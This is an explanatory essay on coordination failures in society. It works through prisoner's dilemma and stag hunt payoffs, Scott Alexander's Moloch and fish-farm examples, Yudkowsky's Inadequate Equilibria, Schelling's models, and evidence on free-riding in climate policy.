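# Coordination failures in society, and whether shared goals can solve them

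## What is a coordination failure?

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could have reached by choosing differently together. Common examples are fishing crews depleting the waters they all live off, and firms helping to cause a slump by laying off staff because they expect one. Each participant can respond sensibly and without malice to what the others do, or to what they expect the others to do, and their combined choices can still produce a result that few or none of them would have picked.

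Writers who see many social problems as coordination failures often propose a shared goal as the remedy. This is usually aggregate wellbeing, the sum of how well each person's life goes, with everyone counted equally. Whether a shared goal would help depends on what keeps the bad outcome in place, which varies from case to case. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has terms for distinguishing these cases.

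### Choices, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a simplified description of a situation. According to *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit in an economics textbook by CORE Econ, the description must cover who the players are, what each can do, who moves when, what each player knows, and what payoff each gets under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes the outcome, and it need not represent money.

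An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. If everybody else drives on the right, you are safer doing the same, so everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. An equilibrium tends to last, whether or not it is good for the people in it.

To judge whether an outcome is bad, economists usually start from a test named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that allows no such change is Pareto efficient. A coordination failure is puzzling because people don't make a Pareto improvement that would benefit everybody.

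### The social dilemma

Suppose you and another person each decide once, without consulting each other, whether to contribute to something that benefits you both ("cooperate") or not ("defect"). Each cell lists your payoff first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each column shows your payoffs for one of the other person's choices. If they cooperate, you get 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If they defect, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets you one point more in either case, so you don't need to guess what they will do. The other person faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so you each get 1 when you could each have had 3.

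In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all are better off if all cooperate. The two-person version is the prisoner's dilemma. CORE Econ illustrates it with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who can each control pests with a pesticide called Toxic Tide or with a gentler method. Both would prefer that they both use the gentler method, but both use Toxic Tide. Some versions with many competitors are called "multipolar traps", in which competition forces everyone to give up something they all value because those who keep it lose out.

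Mutual defection is stable because a lone cooperator's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Neither better information nor an unenforceable promise helps, because you would do better by defecting even if you were certain the other person would cooperate.

The payoffs have to change. A fine of 2 on every defection would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator would then pay 2, which is less than 3, and defecting against another defector would pay minus 1, which is less than 0. A fine of half a point would not be enough, because defecting gains a player a full point in this table. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine. Payoffs include whatever a player cares about, so guilt, if strong enough, would also work.

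### The assurance problem

The other basic case comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the story these payoffs:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

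Here, if the other person hunts stag, your best choice is to hunt stag too, for 4 instead of 3, so you have no temptation to cheat. But if the other person hunts hares, you would get nothing by hunting stag, so your best choice is to hunt hares. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Everyone prefers the stag equilibrium, but they can stay in the hare equilibrium indefinitely. This is an assurance problem, which has a good and a bad equilibrium, and in which each person will do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs.

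If you think the other person will hunt stag with probability *q*, hunting stag is worth 4*q* to you on average, and hunting hare is worth 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if *q* is above three quarters. Skyrms points out that with these numbers a pessimist will hunt hare, and so will a merely cautious person who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either.

Larger groups make this much harder. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could hardly manage it. If the hunt had the same payoffs but needed ten people who decide independently, any one of whom could ruin it, you would need to be about 97 percent sure that each of the other nine would take part for joining to be worthwhile.

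A group also can't easily drift out of the bad equilibrium by experiment. In a large population whose members meet at random in pairs, hare hunters do better as long as fewer than three quarters of the population hunt stag, so people who copy the most successful will hunt hare. Skyrms reports that in models of this kind, with a small amount of random error added, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. But if people in the models can also choose whom they hunt with, and adjust that choice quickly, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and others imitate them.

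To solve an assurance problem, people have to change what they expect of each other, but they don't need to be fined or become more virtuous. When Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, a driver who believed that everyone else would switch had good selfish reasons to switch too.

### How close the two cases are

Changing one payoff can turn an assurance problem into a social dilemma. In the stag hunt, if the payoff for hunting hare while the other person hunts stag rises from 3 to 5, hare becomes the better choice whatever the other person does, though each hunter still does better when both hunt stag than when both hunt hare. Tyran makes the same conversion with a slightly different payoff table in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*.

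Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator, and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. A player can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good in retaliation. Two retaliators can expect a total of 7.5 points each. A constant defector who meets a retaliator can expect 7, because one round of 4 points is followed by mutual defection, and the retaliator can expect 4. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator but still a mistake against a defector, so a player's choice depends on whether they trust the other to cooperate.

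It is therefore not obvious which type a real problem belongs to. CORE Econ models climate policy between the United States and China in two ways. In one version, carrying on as usual is best for each country whatever the other does. The other version is a coordination game. Which version is right depends on what each country would gain by holding out while the other cuts emissions. That is an empirical question, and it can't be answered from the payoff tables.

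### A recession as the economists' example

A firm that expects a recession might dismiss some of its workers, who then spend less. Other firms lose sales, take this as a sign that the recession has arrived, and dismiss workers too. Each firm was right to expect weak demand because the others expected it too.

*Coordination Failures* (Howitt, 2001) describes a similar loop in hiring. Firms expect customers to be hard to find, so they put less effort into recruiting. Vacancies fall, the unemployed take longer to find work, incomes drop, and people buy less, which makes customers hard to find. Had firms expected customers to be easy to find, that expectation would have come true in the same way. Workers can't break the loop by offering to work for less, because their problem is finding an employer with an opening.

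In an Econlib article on new Keynesian economics, N. Gregory Mankiw gives a simpler numerical example about prices. An economy has two firms, and the money supply has just fallen. If both firms cut their prices, they avoid a recession and earn $30 each. If neither does, they earn $15 each. If only one cuts, it earns $5 and the other earns $15. This is a stag hunt in which cutting prices corresponds to hunting the stag. A firm should cut if it thinks the chance that the other will cut is above 40 percent. This threshold is lower than the one the hunters faced, but two sufficiently pessimistic firms will still keep their prices unchanged.

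Tyran notes that economists dispute the theory's relevance because it is difficult to test outside the laboratory. Howitt, who helped develop the theory, has a more fundamental objection, which is that its models assume people anticipate one another's behaviour about as well as anyone could, yet still fail to settle on the good equilibrium. The models also can't predict the effects of a policy change, because they don't explain how an economy arrives at one equilibrium rather than another. The recession is therefore best taken as an illustration of the mechanism, and how much of any actual recession the mechanism explains remains an open question.

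### Narrow and broad uses of the term

Economists often use "coordination failure" only for assurance problems. Howitt recounts that the phrase used to refer to markets that failed to match supply with demand, and that it took on its present sense in the 1980s, when macroeconomists began to build models with several equilibria. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, gave that sense its standard form, in which an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity although a better equilibrium exists, because no single player gains by moving first. *Inequality and Coordination* (2026) still defines the term by a "bad" equilibrium and a better one. Tyran, who is stricter than most, attributes coordination failure to uncertainty about what others will do, and not to conflict of interest. On that usage, the prisoner's dilemma is a "cooperation problem"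 rather than a coordination failure.

Popular writers rarely make the distinction. Conceptually's *Coordination Problems*, an explainer for general readers, uses the prisoner's dilemma as its main example and also cites carbon emissions and doping in sport. In *Coordination / Cooperation*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, Ruby separates the two ideas but treats them as closely related, and writes that "many failures of civilization are failures of coordination". Some economists also use "coordination failure" broadly. In *Coordination Failures*, Bowles and Chen (2025) include overfishing and tax competition between countries.

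The broad use of the term is convenient for discussing how people end up with results that none of them wants, since both tables contain such results. It is unhelpful for choosing a remedy. A campaign to build trust is a sensible response to a stag hunt, but in a social dilemma it mostly makes people easier to exploit.

### When somebody prefers things as they are

Many bad situations are not coordination failures, even when they are unfair. For example, a tenant would like a lower rent, but the landlord would not. Each pound off the rent is a pound the tenant gains and the landlord loses, so there is no other rent that both would prefer. This is a distributive conflict, a dispute in which some people gain from the present arrangement and would lose if it changed.

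The Pareto test doesn't rank two outcomes when each is better for somebody, so it can't settle disputes over which to choose. In an example from CORE Econ, some people have more food than they need while others starve. This allocation is still Pareto efficient as long as the well-fed get even a little enjoyment from what they eat, because feeding the hungry would mean taking food from them. Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, is therefore a very weak defence of an outcome.

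Coordination problems can also involve conflict. In another CORE Econ example, two software engineers, Astrid and Bettina, both do better if they use the same programming language. If both use Java, Astrid earns $4,000 and Bettina $3,000. If both use C++, Astrid earns $3,000 and Bettina $6,000. Suppose they have settled on Java. Switching to C++ would raise their joint earnings from $7,000 to $9,000, but Astrid would sensibly refuse because it would cost her $1,000. If Bettina can pay her between $1,000 and $3,000 to switch, both come out ahead. Compensation can therefore turn a distributive conflict into a change that everyone wants, if the winners can pay and the losers believe they will.

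### Three senses of a shared goal

"Give everyone the same goal" sounds like one proposal, but people use it for three.

A shared goal can mean a motive that people share: each person actually wants the same thing, such as the greatest total wellbeing, and acts on it. Such a goal changes the payoffs because it changes what the players care about.

A shared goal can mean a mandate, the official purpose of an institution such as a ministry or a UN agency. The institution pursues the goal through taxes, fines or rules, and the people who live under them may still care only about their own affairs. A fishing authority with a mandate to preserve the stock needs officials who follow the mandate and the power to fine fishermen, but it doesn't need the fishermen to be public-spirited. Bowles similarly distinguishes between two kinds of remedy for environmental problems, government policy and the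 combination of people's concern for one another and their repeated dealings.

It can also mean an agreed test for judging outcomes. Economists call a formal version of this test a social welfare function, which Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Equilibrium* defines as a formula that combines everyone's utility, or level of satisfaction, into a single measure. This can rank outcomes that the Pareto criterion can't. If we measure the engineers' wellbeing by their earnings, C++ ranks higher, with a total of 9 against 7, even if Astrid disagrees.

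Arguments for shared goals often work for one of these senses but not for another. Even if both players in the social dilemma judge that 3 each is better than 1 each, they will still defect, because sharing that judgement doesn't change what either of them gains by defecting.

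## How can a society reach results that nobody in it wants?

The best-known popular answer is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in a poem for whatever fills the modern world with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Alexander uses it for incentives that nobody designed or controls. He argues that people can all hate the way things are and still all keep them going, because each person would lose by being the one to stop.

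Alexander begins with a deliberately extreme case. A country has two rules. Everybody must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. If you expect your neighbours to enforce the rules, you will shock yourself and help to kill anyone who refuses. The system needs no dictator and can persist even if every citizen hates it. This is an assurance problem, because if everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. Many of his other cases are social dilemmas, which are harder to escape.

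### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's main worked example comes from his *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017, reposted from about five years earlier). A thousand companies each run one fish farm on the same lake. In clean water a farm earns $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. With a thousand farms, the waste wipes out all the profit. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every company installs one and earns $700 a month.

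One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start to copy him. Alexander gives the profits when one farm and when 400 farms have disconnected, and the rest follow from his assumptions:

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
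| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 999 | $1 | –$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 however many others have already disconnected theirs. But his waste also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so each disconnection leaves the 1,000 farms together $700 a month worse off. This makes the lake a social dilemma. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the farmers without filters earn less than they did when everybody had one.

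Once 400 farmers have turned off their filters, Steve sees that the losses will grow and proposes a pact to keep the filters on. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, and other farmers start turning off their filters again. The pact has no penalties, so a farmer can still gain $299 by turning off his filter. It also gives each farmer a reason not to sign, because he earns the most if he is the only one outside a pact that everybody else keeps.

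Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. On these numbers, a reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough. Putting the farms under one owner would also help, because a filter saves its owner $1 a month on every farm he has. A company with more than 300 farms would run filters on all of them without anyone telling it to, whereas each of the thousand separate owners bears only a thousandth of the damage he does and so has no such reason to filter. Splitting the lake into private plots would not help, because dirty water crosses the boundaries.

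### Why good intentions don't survive

So far nobody on the lake has been forced to disconnect his filter. A farmer who loves clean water could keep his and live on $699 a month, or on $400. But once more than 700 farms have disconnected, as the bottom of the table shows, a farmer with a filter loses money every month. The last farmer with a filter loses $299 a month while his neighbours just about break even. He goes bankrupt, and whoever buys the farm probably won't run a filter.

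In Alexander's mechanism, therefore, people first have an incentive to defect, and selection then removes those who refuse, whatever their reasons. He calls the result a multipolar trap. The competitors end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but all of them have lost whatever they gave up to compete.

Selection can work even when nobody makes a decision. Alexander imagines rats on an island so full that some of each generation must starve. The rats make art, but one sect gives it up to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Suppose the sect starts as 1 percent of the population and its members each leave, on average, 5 percent more surviving young than the artists do. It will make up 99 percent after about 190 generations, even if no artist ever changes its mind.

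Clothing manufacturers can be in the same position. An owner and most of his rivals might like to pay their workers more, but an owner who does it alone has to raise his prices and loses his customers to the others. Alexander argues that customers would see the same low wages whether the owners were greedy or only trying to stay in business.

The difference between incentives and selection matters to anyone who hopes to fix such problems by changing what people want. If only incentives are involved, a person who cares enough can ignore them and accept the loss. If selection also removes those who ignore the incentives, changing what one person wants mostly changes who remains in the industry.

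Selection works only if the winning trait passes from one generation to the next, which often doesn't happen. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, a group of Christians who try to have as many children as they can. The movement calculates that if it began at 2 percent of the population and had eight children per family while everyone else had two, it would make up half the population within three generations. But it also admits that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, each couple would replace itself with an average of only 1.6 members, and the movement would shrink.

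A bad result can also persist when competition is too weak to ruin anybody. When Alexander wrote, 9 percent of Americans liked Congress, but among those who knew who their own representative was, 62 percent approved of that person. Representatives win re-election by pleasing their own districts, so each can do well by local standards while Congress as a whole does badly.

### What has held the process back

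Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not stripped away music and other things that people could trade for an advantage. Coordination is the only reason he considers good.

One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it have more food than they could want, until they and later arrivals have eaten it all. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty, and that people can spend time on art and philosophy because they do not yet have to compete for every remaining resource.

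Physical limits also help prevent the worst results. A slave owner who refused his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them, so extreme cruelty is unprofitable. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who found that ancient slave owners commonly paid wages and often granted freedom. Moes attributed this to calculation, because an owner can't easily tell by watching whether a skilled slave is working as hard as he could.

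Competition also sometimes happens to serve people's values. An Ethiopian coffee plantation may be struggling to survive against other plantations, but it can't sell bad coffee to Americans or hire Ethiopians on terms they would refuse. Elections constrain politicians in a similar way. Alexander stresses that this protection fails easily. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, it will use the pesticide. If five workers turn up for every job, wages fall. And this competition doesn't protect a rare bird on the plantation's land unless customers or workers care about it.

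Coordination means an agreement plus some way of enforcing it. Governments enforce agreements with laws and police, and students do so by shunning classmates who cheat. But enforcers have rivals and careers of their own, so they too can end up with results that none of them wants.

Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints. Stimulants and tracking devices would let a slave owner push slaves past the old physical limits, and robots don't need food or sleep. If companies no longer need human workers, people will have no wages to spend, and companies will have no commercial reason to care what they want. Better propaganda makes it easier to win elections without governing well. He grants that the internet helps people organise, but expects it to produce markets that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligent machine, far more capable than any human, would hold most of the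 power in any dispute, and agreements among everyone else would no longer bind it. He proposes putting a single guardian that shares human values in charge of everything.

This forecast gives a direction but no dates or rates, and some parts are better supported than others. The point about workers follows directly from the coffee example. If the plantation treats people decently only because it needs them, it will stop when it no longer needs them. The claim that spare resources will run out is less certain, because it requires the number of competitors to grow until they have used up the surplus. Alexander calls a population explosion driven by biology or culture "a philosophical toy at best" and relies instead on future technology that could copy workers as quickly as a computer copies files.

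### Failures that hold one another in place

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, makes a related argument in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. While Alexander mostly describes competitors who drag one another down, Yudkowsky describes professionals who each do what their job rewards, in institutions that together fail at something simple. He sorts the causes into three groups, though he admits the sorting is somewhat arbitrary: the people who decide don't bear the results, the people who know something can't make others believe it, and everybody is stuck in a bad equilibrium that nobody can leave on their own.

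Yudkowsky's main case concerns infants who are fed through a vein because they can't absorb food through the gut, often because their bowel is too short. For decades the fat in the standard American mixture came from soybean oil, and many of the infants developed liver disease. He quotes a trial of infants who already had liver damage. Of the 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and six needed a transplant. In 2012, he writes, Boston Children's Hospital was the only hospital in the country that could supply the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

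The people who would have had to act had little incentive to do so. A scientist who ran a large trial to confirm the early results would have received little credit, because universities and journals give most of it to whoever made the discovery. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture risked her job, and a hospital that kept her on risked a lawsuit. The infants, who would have gained the most, had no say.

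Somebody who knew about fish oil could have raised the alarm, but hundreds of people with weaker causes do the same, and a busy official can't tell them apart. Yudkowsky compares this to the market for used cars. A good car may be worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a dud offers only $8,000. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average car on offer gets worse and buyers offer even less. He thinks the same has happened with public outrage, where false alarms are so common that people take little notice of an honest one. Hospitals have a similar problem with death rates, because the first one to publish would give patients an alarming number and nothing to compare it with.

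Academic science is in a bad equilibrium. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities look at those journals because the best work is in them. An editor who required independent confirmation of every finding would lose papers to other journals, and a university that ignored prestige would hire weaker candidates. This part of the problem is an assurance problem, because if editors and universities all changed their standards together, none of them would gain by changing back.

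Yudkowsky's main addition to Alexander's account is that these obstacles help keep one another in place. He warns donors against just paying for the missing trial, because the doctors, hospitals and regulators who would have to act on its results would still face the same incentives. An article in Mises Wire, a free-market institute's magazine, mostly blames regulation, which is one part of Yudkowsky's account.

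His earlier example was infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins, which used to kill 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist, with steps such as washing your hands, could cut infections by half or more, but hospitals took years to adopt it widely. Infections eventually fell by 43 percent as hospitals took up such precautions. According to a note in the book, one reason was probably a law that tied federal payments to hospitals' success in reducing infections. That would fit the argument, since the law changed hospitals' incentives without changing their staff.

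### How well the medical case holds up

Medical researchers support the main claim of the infant story but are less sure about the cause. Feeding through a vein keeps these infants alive, but many develop liver disease. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion* (2012) reports the disease in up to 60 percent of those who need such feeding long-term. *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates*, a 2023 pilot study, reports up to 85 percent for newborns.

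Soybean oil is one of several possible causes of the disease. *Anti-Inflammatory and Anti-Fibrotic Profile of Fish Oil Emulsions* reports that evidence of its contribution was growing by 2014. But *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion* lists premature birth as the most important risk factor, followed by infection from the feeding tube, and treats how fat mixtures cause the disease as unresolved.

Yudkowsky blames too much omega-6 and too little omega-3 fatty acid. But the two oils also differ in their plant sterols. *Modifying Serum Plant Sterol Concentrations* (2019) reports about 303 micrograms per millilitre of one, sitosterol, in the soybean mixture and no detectable sitosterol in the fish-oil one. Doctors also suspect that more than one gram of fat per kilogram of body weight a day contributes to the disease, according to a 2016 review, *Omega-3 Fatty Acids in Modern Parenteral Nutrition*.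 Switching an infant from a large dose of soybean oil to a small dose of fish oil therefore changes the fatty acids, the sterols and the dose at the same time.

Bharadwaj, Gohel and colleagues (2015) called the treatment promising in *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion* but found no consensus on how to manage the liver disease it treats. Fessatou, Kourti and colleagues (2023) were still reviewing the evidence case by case in *Improvement in Intestinal-Failure-Associated Liver Disease by Using Parenteral Fish Oil as Monotherapy*.

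Yudkowsky's word for the soybean mixture, "poison", is therefore too strong. The lack of firm evidence after so many years does fit his claim that nobody had a good enough reason to pay for a large trial, but it may also be because rare diseases are hard to study. By his own figures, only about a thousand American infants a year are born with short bowel syndrome, the condition behind his example. The old arrangement was hard to leave, but the US Food and Drug Administration has since approved the fish-oil mixture, largely thanks to one determined pharmacist, Kathleen Gura, who had a hospital's support.

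### Schelling and the hanged man

The idea is much older than either writer. The economist Thomas Schelling built a book around it. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (Schelling, 1978) distinguishes how well each person adapts to a social environment from how good an environment people create together. People can adapt very well and still make a miserable place to live. Schelling warned readers not to take the word "equilibrium" as approval. His example was a hanged man, who is in equilibrium once his body stops swinging, though nobody would say he is all right.

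His examples were mostly small. *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, lists several. People send holiday cards to anyone they expect a card from, so they keep exchanging cards that everybody is sick of. Drivers stuck behind an accident feel they have earned a look by waiting, so they slow down too when they reach it, and the queue behind them gets longer.

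Schelling's most famous example is residential segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he put members of two groups on a simple map and let each person move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Each move changes the mix in both the old and new neighbourhoods, which can leave someone else with too few neighbours from their own group. The groups can end up far more separated than the individuals' preferences would suggest.

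Schelling's model showed that segregation on this scale can arise without anyone intending it, but not that segregation in American cities arose that way. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a researcher's reference page, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. Schelling himself left out segregation that organisations impose.

### What the argument says about people

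Schelling also concluded from his model that you usually can't infer individual motives from an overall pattern. People who like the no-villain argument tend to mention that a terrible result doesn't prove terrible people caused it, but leave out that it doesn't prove everyone involved was decent either. Alexander and Yudkowsky need to claim only that the incentives would produce much the same result with better people in the same positions.

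The argument can apply even when someone is clearly at fault. In another example from the *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a company called Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year. It does something horrible that earns it $10 million a year and offends all of them. The only rival charges $150. A customer who leaves in protest pays $50 more and takes $100 from a company with sales of $100 million. More than 100,000 customers would have to leave for the horrible act to become unprofitable. If that many did, almost any one of them could go back to the cheaper widgets without changing the outcome.

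Somebody at Wanda's Widgets is plainly to blame for the act, but the incentives explain why a million people who object to it keep paying for it.

Incentives also don't excuse everyone equally. Steve could have kept his filter and lived on nearly $700 a month, but he chose not to. Once 900 others have given up their filters, a farmer loses $200 a month if he keeps his and makes $99 if he gives it up.

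## How many social problems fit this account?

Nobody has a complete list of social problems, so we can't calculate what percentage fit this account. But you can test each problem by asking whether every party would accept the alternative if someone could guarantee it. If they all would, they face a coordination failure, and the difficulty is reaching the alternative together. If some would still refuse, the problem is at least partly a distributive conflict.

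The guarantee that others will cooperate removes one reason for refusing but not another. A fish farmer on a fully polluted lake may turn down a filter pact because he expects the others to cheat. If he is promised that all thousand filters will run, he will gladly join, since his profit will rise from nothing to $700 a month. No promise about other people's behaviour will change the mind of a landlord who refuses to lower the rent, because she isn't worried about cheating.

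Whether a problem fits this account can depend on when you ask. Mike earns $999 a month by leaving his filter off while his neighbours run theirs. He would refuse a guaranteed clean lake because it would cost him $299 a month, but he would accept once everyone else had turned their filters off too.

### A formal version of the test

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

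1. Several players decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and an advantage that harms the others.
3. Each does better by taking the advantage, whatever the others do.
4. Every player prefers universal restraint to universal defection.
5. Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of any authority above the players.

The third and fourth conditions together define a social dilemma, and the fourth is nearly the same as the guarantee test.

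A problem can fit the account even if some players have no wish to cheat. In one of Dasdan's examples, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The first player is willing to cooperate if the second does, but the second gains by defecting whatever the first does. The first player can work this out, so both defect.

Most real disputes are about the fourth condition, and mathematics can't settle them, because whoever builds the model decides who counts as a player. Dasdan mainly considers working hours. In his model, firms that become more productive could shorten the working week, but they expand output to take customers from one another. Under certain conditions, every firm and worker would be better off if all the firms limited their output. The model leaves out the buyers, who would get fewer goods for the same money and might object. Dasdan acknowledges this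 and claims the result only for firms and workers.

He doesn't claim that the drone war between Russia and Ukraine meets the fourth condition, since a limit on drones might favour one side. He grants that a company that expects to win the race to advanced AI may prefer racing to shared restraint, though he argues that the risk of catastrophe should change its mind. But he assumes that restraint on climate change would benefit all the nations and firms involved, although some of those firms disagree.

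### Climate policy

On the standard account, climate change is a social dilemma among countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, but the whole world shares the benefit. Each country also benefits from other countries' cuts, even if it makes none itself. There is no world government to impose fines, so each country is tempted to free-ride, or leave the effort to others.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) challenged this account as it applies to climate policy. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reasoned, governments should hold back when others do, and should do little without a treaty that restrains free-riders. They found that governments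 adopted climate policies whatever other countries were doing, with or without such a treaty.

Another explanation for countries' climate policies is distributive conflict within each country. Climate policy threatens oil companies, coal mines and the towns that depend on them, while it helps firms that make clean equipment and people whom a hotter climate would hurt. On this view, a country's policy depends mostly on which side has more power.

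Some well-known episodes fit this account. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, but the European Union still opened its carbon market in 2005. In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, while every other economy in the top 20 cut its emissions or slowed their growth, according to a UN report covered in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) reports that China's environment minister said the absence of individual countries won't slow the negotiations. The emissions figures are better evidence than the minister's promise, but they cover only one year, and emissions also depend on economic growth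 and the price of solar panels.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions, because standard models of free-riding imply neither pattern. For example, suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in your country. Even a purely selfish government would make every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, with or without a treaty. It would skip the cuts that cost between $10 and $100, although the world would gain from them. If the damage per tonne stays the same whatever other countries emit, the government will make the same choices whatever their policies are. It is free-riding, but its behaviour matches what Aklin and Mildenberger found.

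The two defended their position in a rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). But as the reply shows, both theories predict the weak climate policy we see, so that weakness alone can't decide between them. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that current policies will lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and finds that collective progress has essentially stalled for five years.

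Country size can help test the theories because they differ in what they predict about it. A large country suffers a larger share of the damage from its own emissions than a small one does, so if free-riding were the main obstacle, large countries should put higher prices on carbon. Carbon prices in 2020 showed no reliable sign of this, even after adjusting for other differences between countries.

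Another test is how governments respond to one another. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examined climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries were more likely to pass such laws after a year in which others had passed many. In many models of free-riding, by contrast, a country does less when others do more, because its own cuts then add less.

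Melnick also looked at American elections. If other governments were free-riding on the United States, they should have done more after Donald Trump won in 2016 and less after Joe Biden won in 2020. The rate at which other countries passed climate laws fell slightly after Trump's victory, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. After Biden's victory, the probability that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, against an average of about 12 percent. Melnick treats these results as a check on the models' assumptions, not as proof of cause and effect. Something that affected all countries at once, such as cheaper clean technology, could have produced part of this pattern.

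Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that invests heavily in clean energy signals that it expects the investment to pay off, which encourages others to do the same. But its emissions cuts also leave other countries with less to gain from making their own, so they are still tempted to free-ride. Which effect is stronger depends on how optimistic governments are about clean energy compared with the risk they would be taking.

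The evidence from climate pledges and experiments is mixed. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* calculates that for every tonne the United States pledged to cut under the Paris Agreement, the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. The ratio can't show what other countries would have pledged if the United States had pledged nothing. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Pledges by foreign governments raised public support for ambitious policy only when they were unconditional. This suggests that voters notice what other countries do, but that conditional pledges don't persuade them.

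Fear of free-riders did matter in a laboratory negotiation experiment by Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024). When commitments could only become more ambitious over time, as the Paris Agreement intends, participants made cautious commitments to protect themselves. Negotiating more often helped them build trust.

The guarantee test applies to firms as well as countries. A steelmaker may oppose a carbon price because its foreign rivals don't pay one, and drop its objection if they all do. A coal company would oppose a carbon price even if the whole world adopted it. Climate change is therefore partly a coordination failure and partly a distributive conflict. The evidence counts against the simple view that governments refuse to act until others do, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause. A treaty with penalties could satisfy the steelmaker, but a government would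 still have to overcome the coal company's opposition or buy it out.

### Why the smaller side often wins

Changes that would help many people and hurt few often fail. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a limit on sugar imports earns each of ten producers an extra $10 million a year and costs each of 100 million households $2 a year. In total, the households lose twice as much as the producers gain. But if a lobbying campaign costs $1 million, any one producer would profit by paying for all of it. A household that joined a campaign against the limit would save at most $2 a year, and would save just as much if other people did the work.

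The households are therefore in a social dilemma with one another, and their failure to organise helps the producers win the distributive conflict. Olson argued that large groups can organise, but that they usually need to offer members something outsiders can't get, such as a trade union's insurance.

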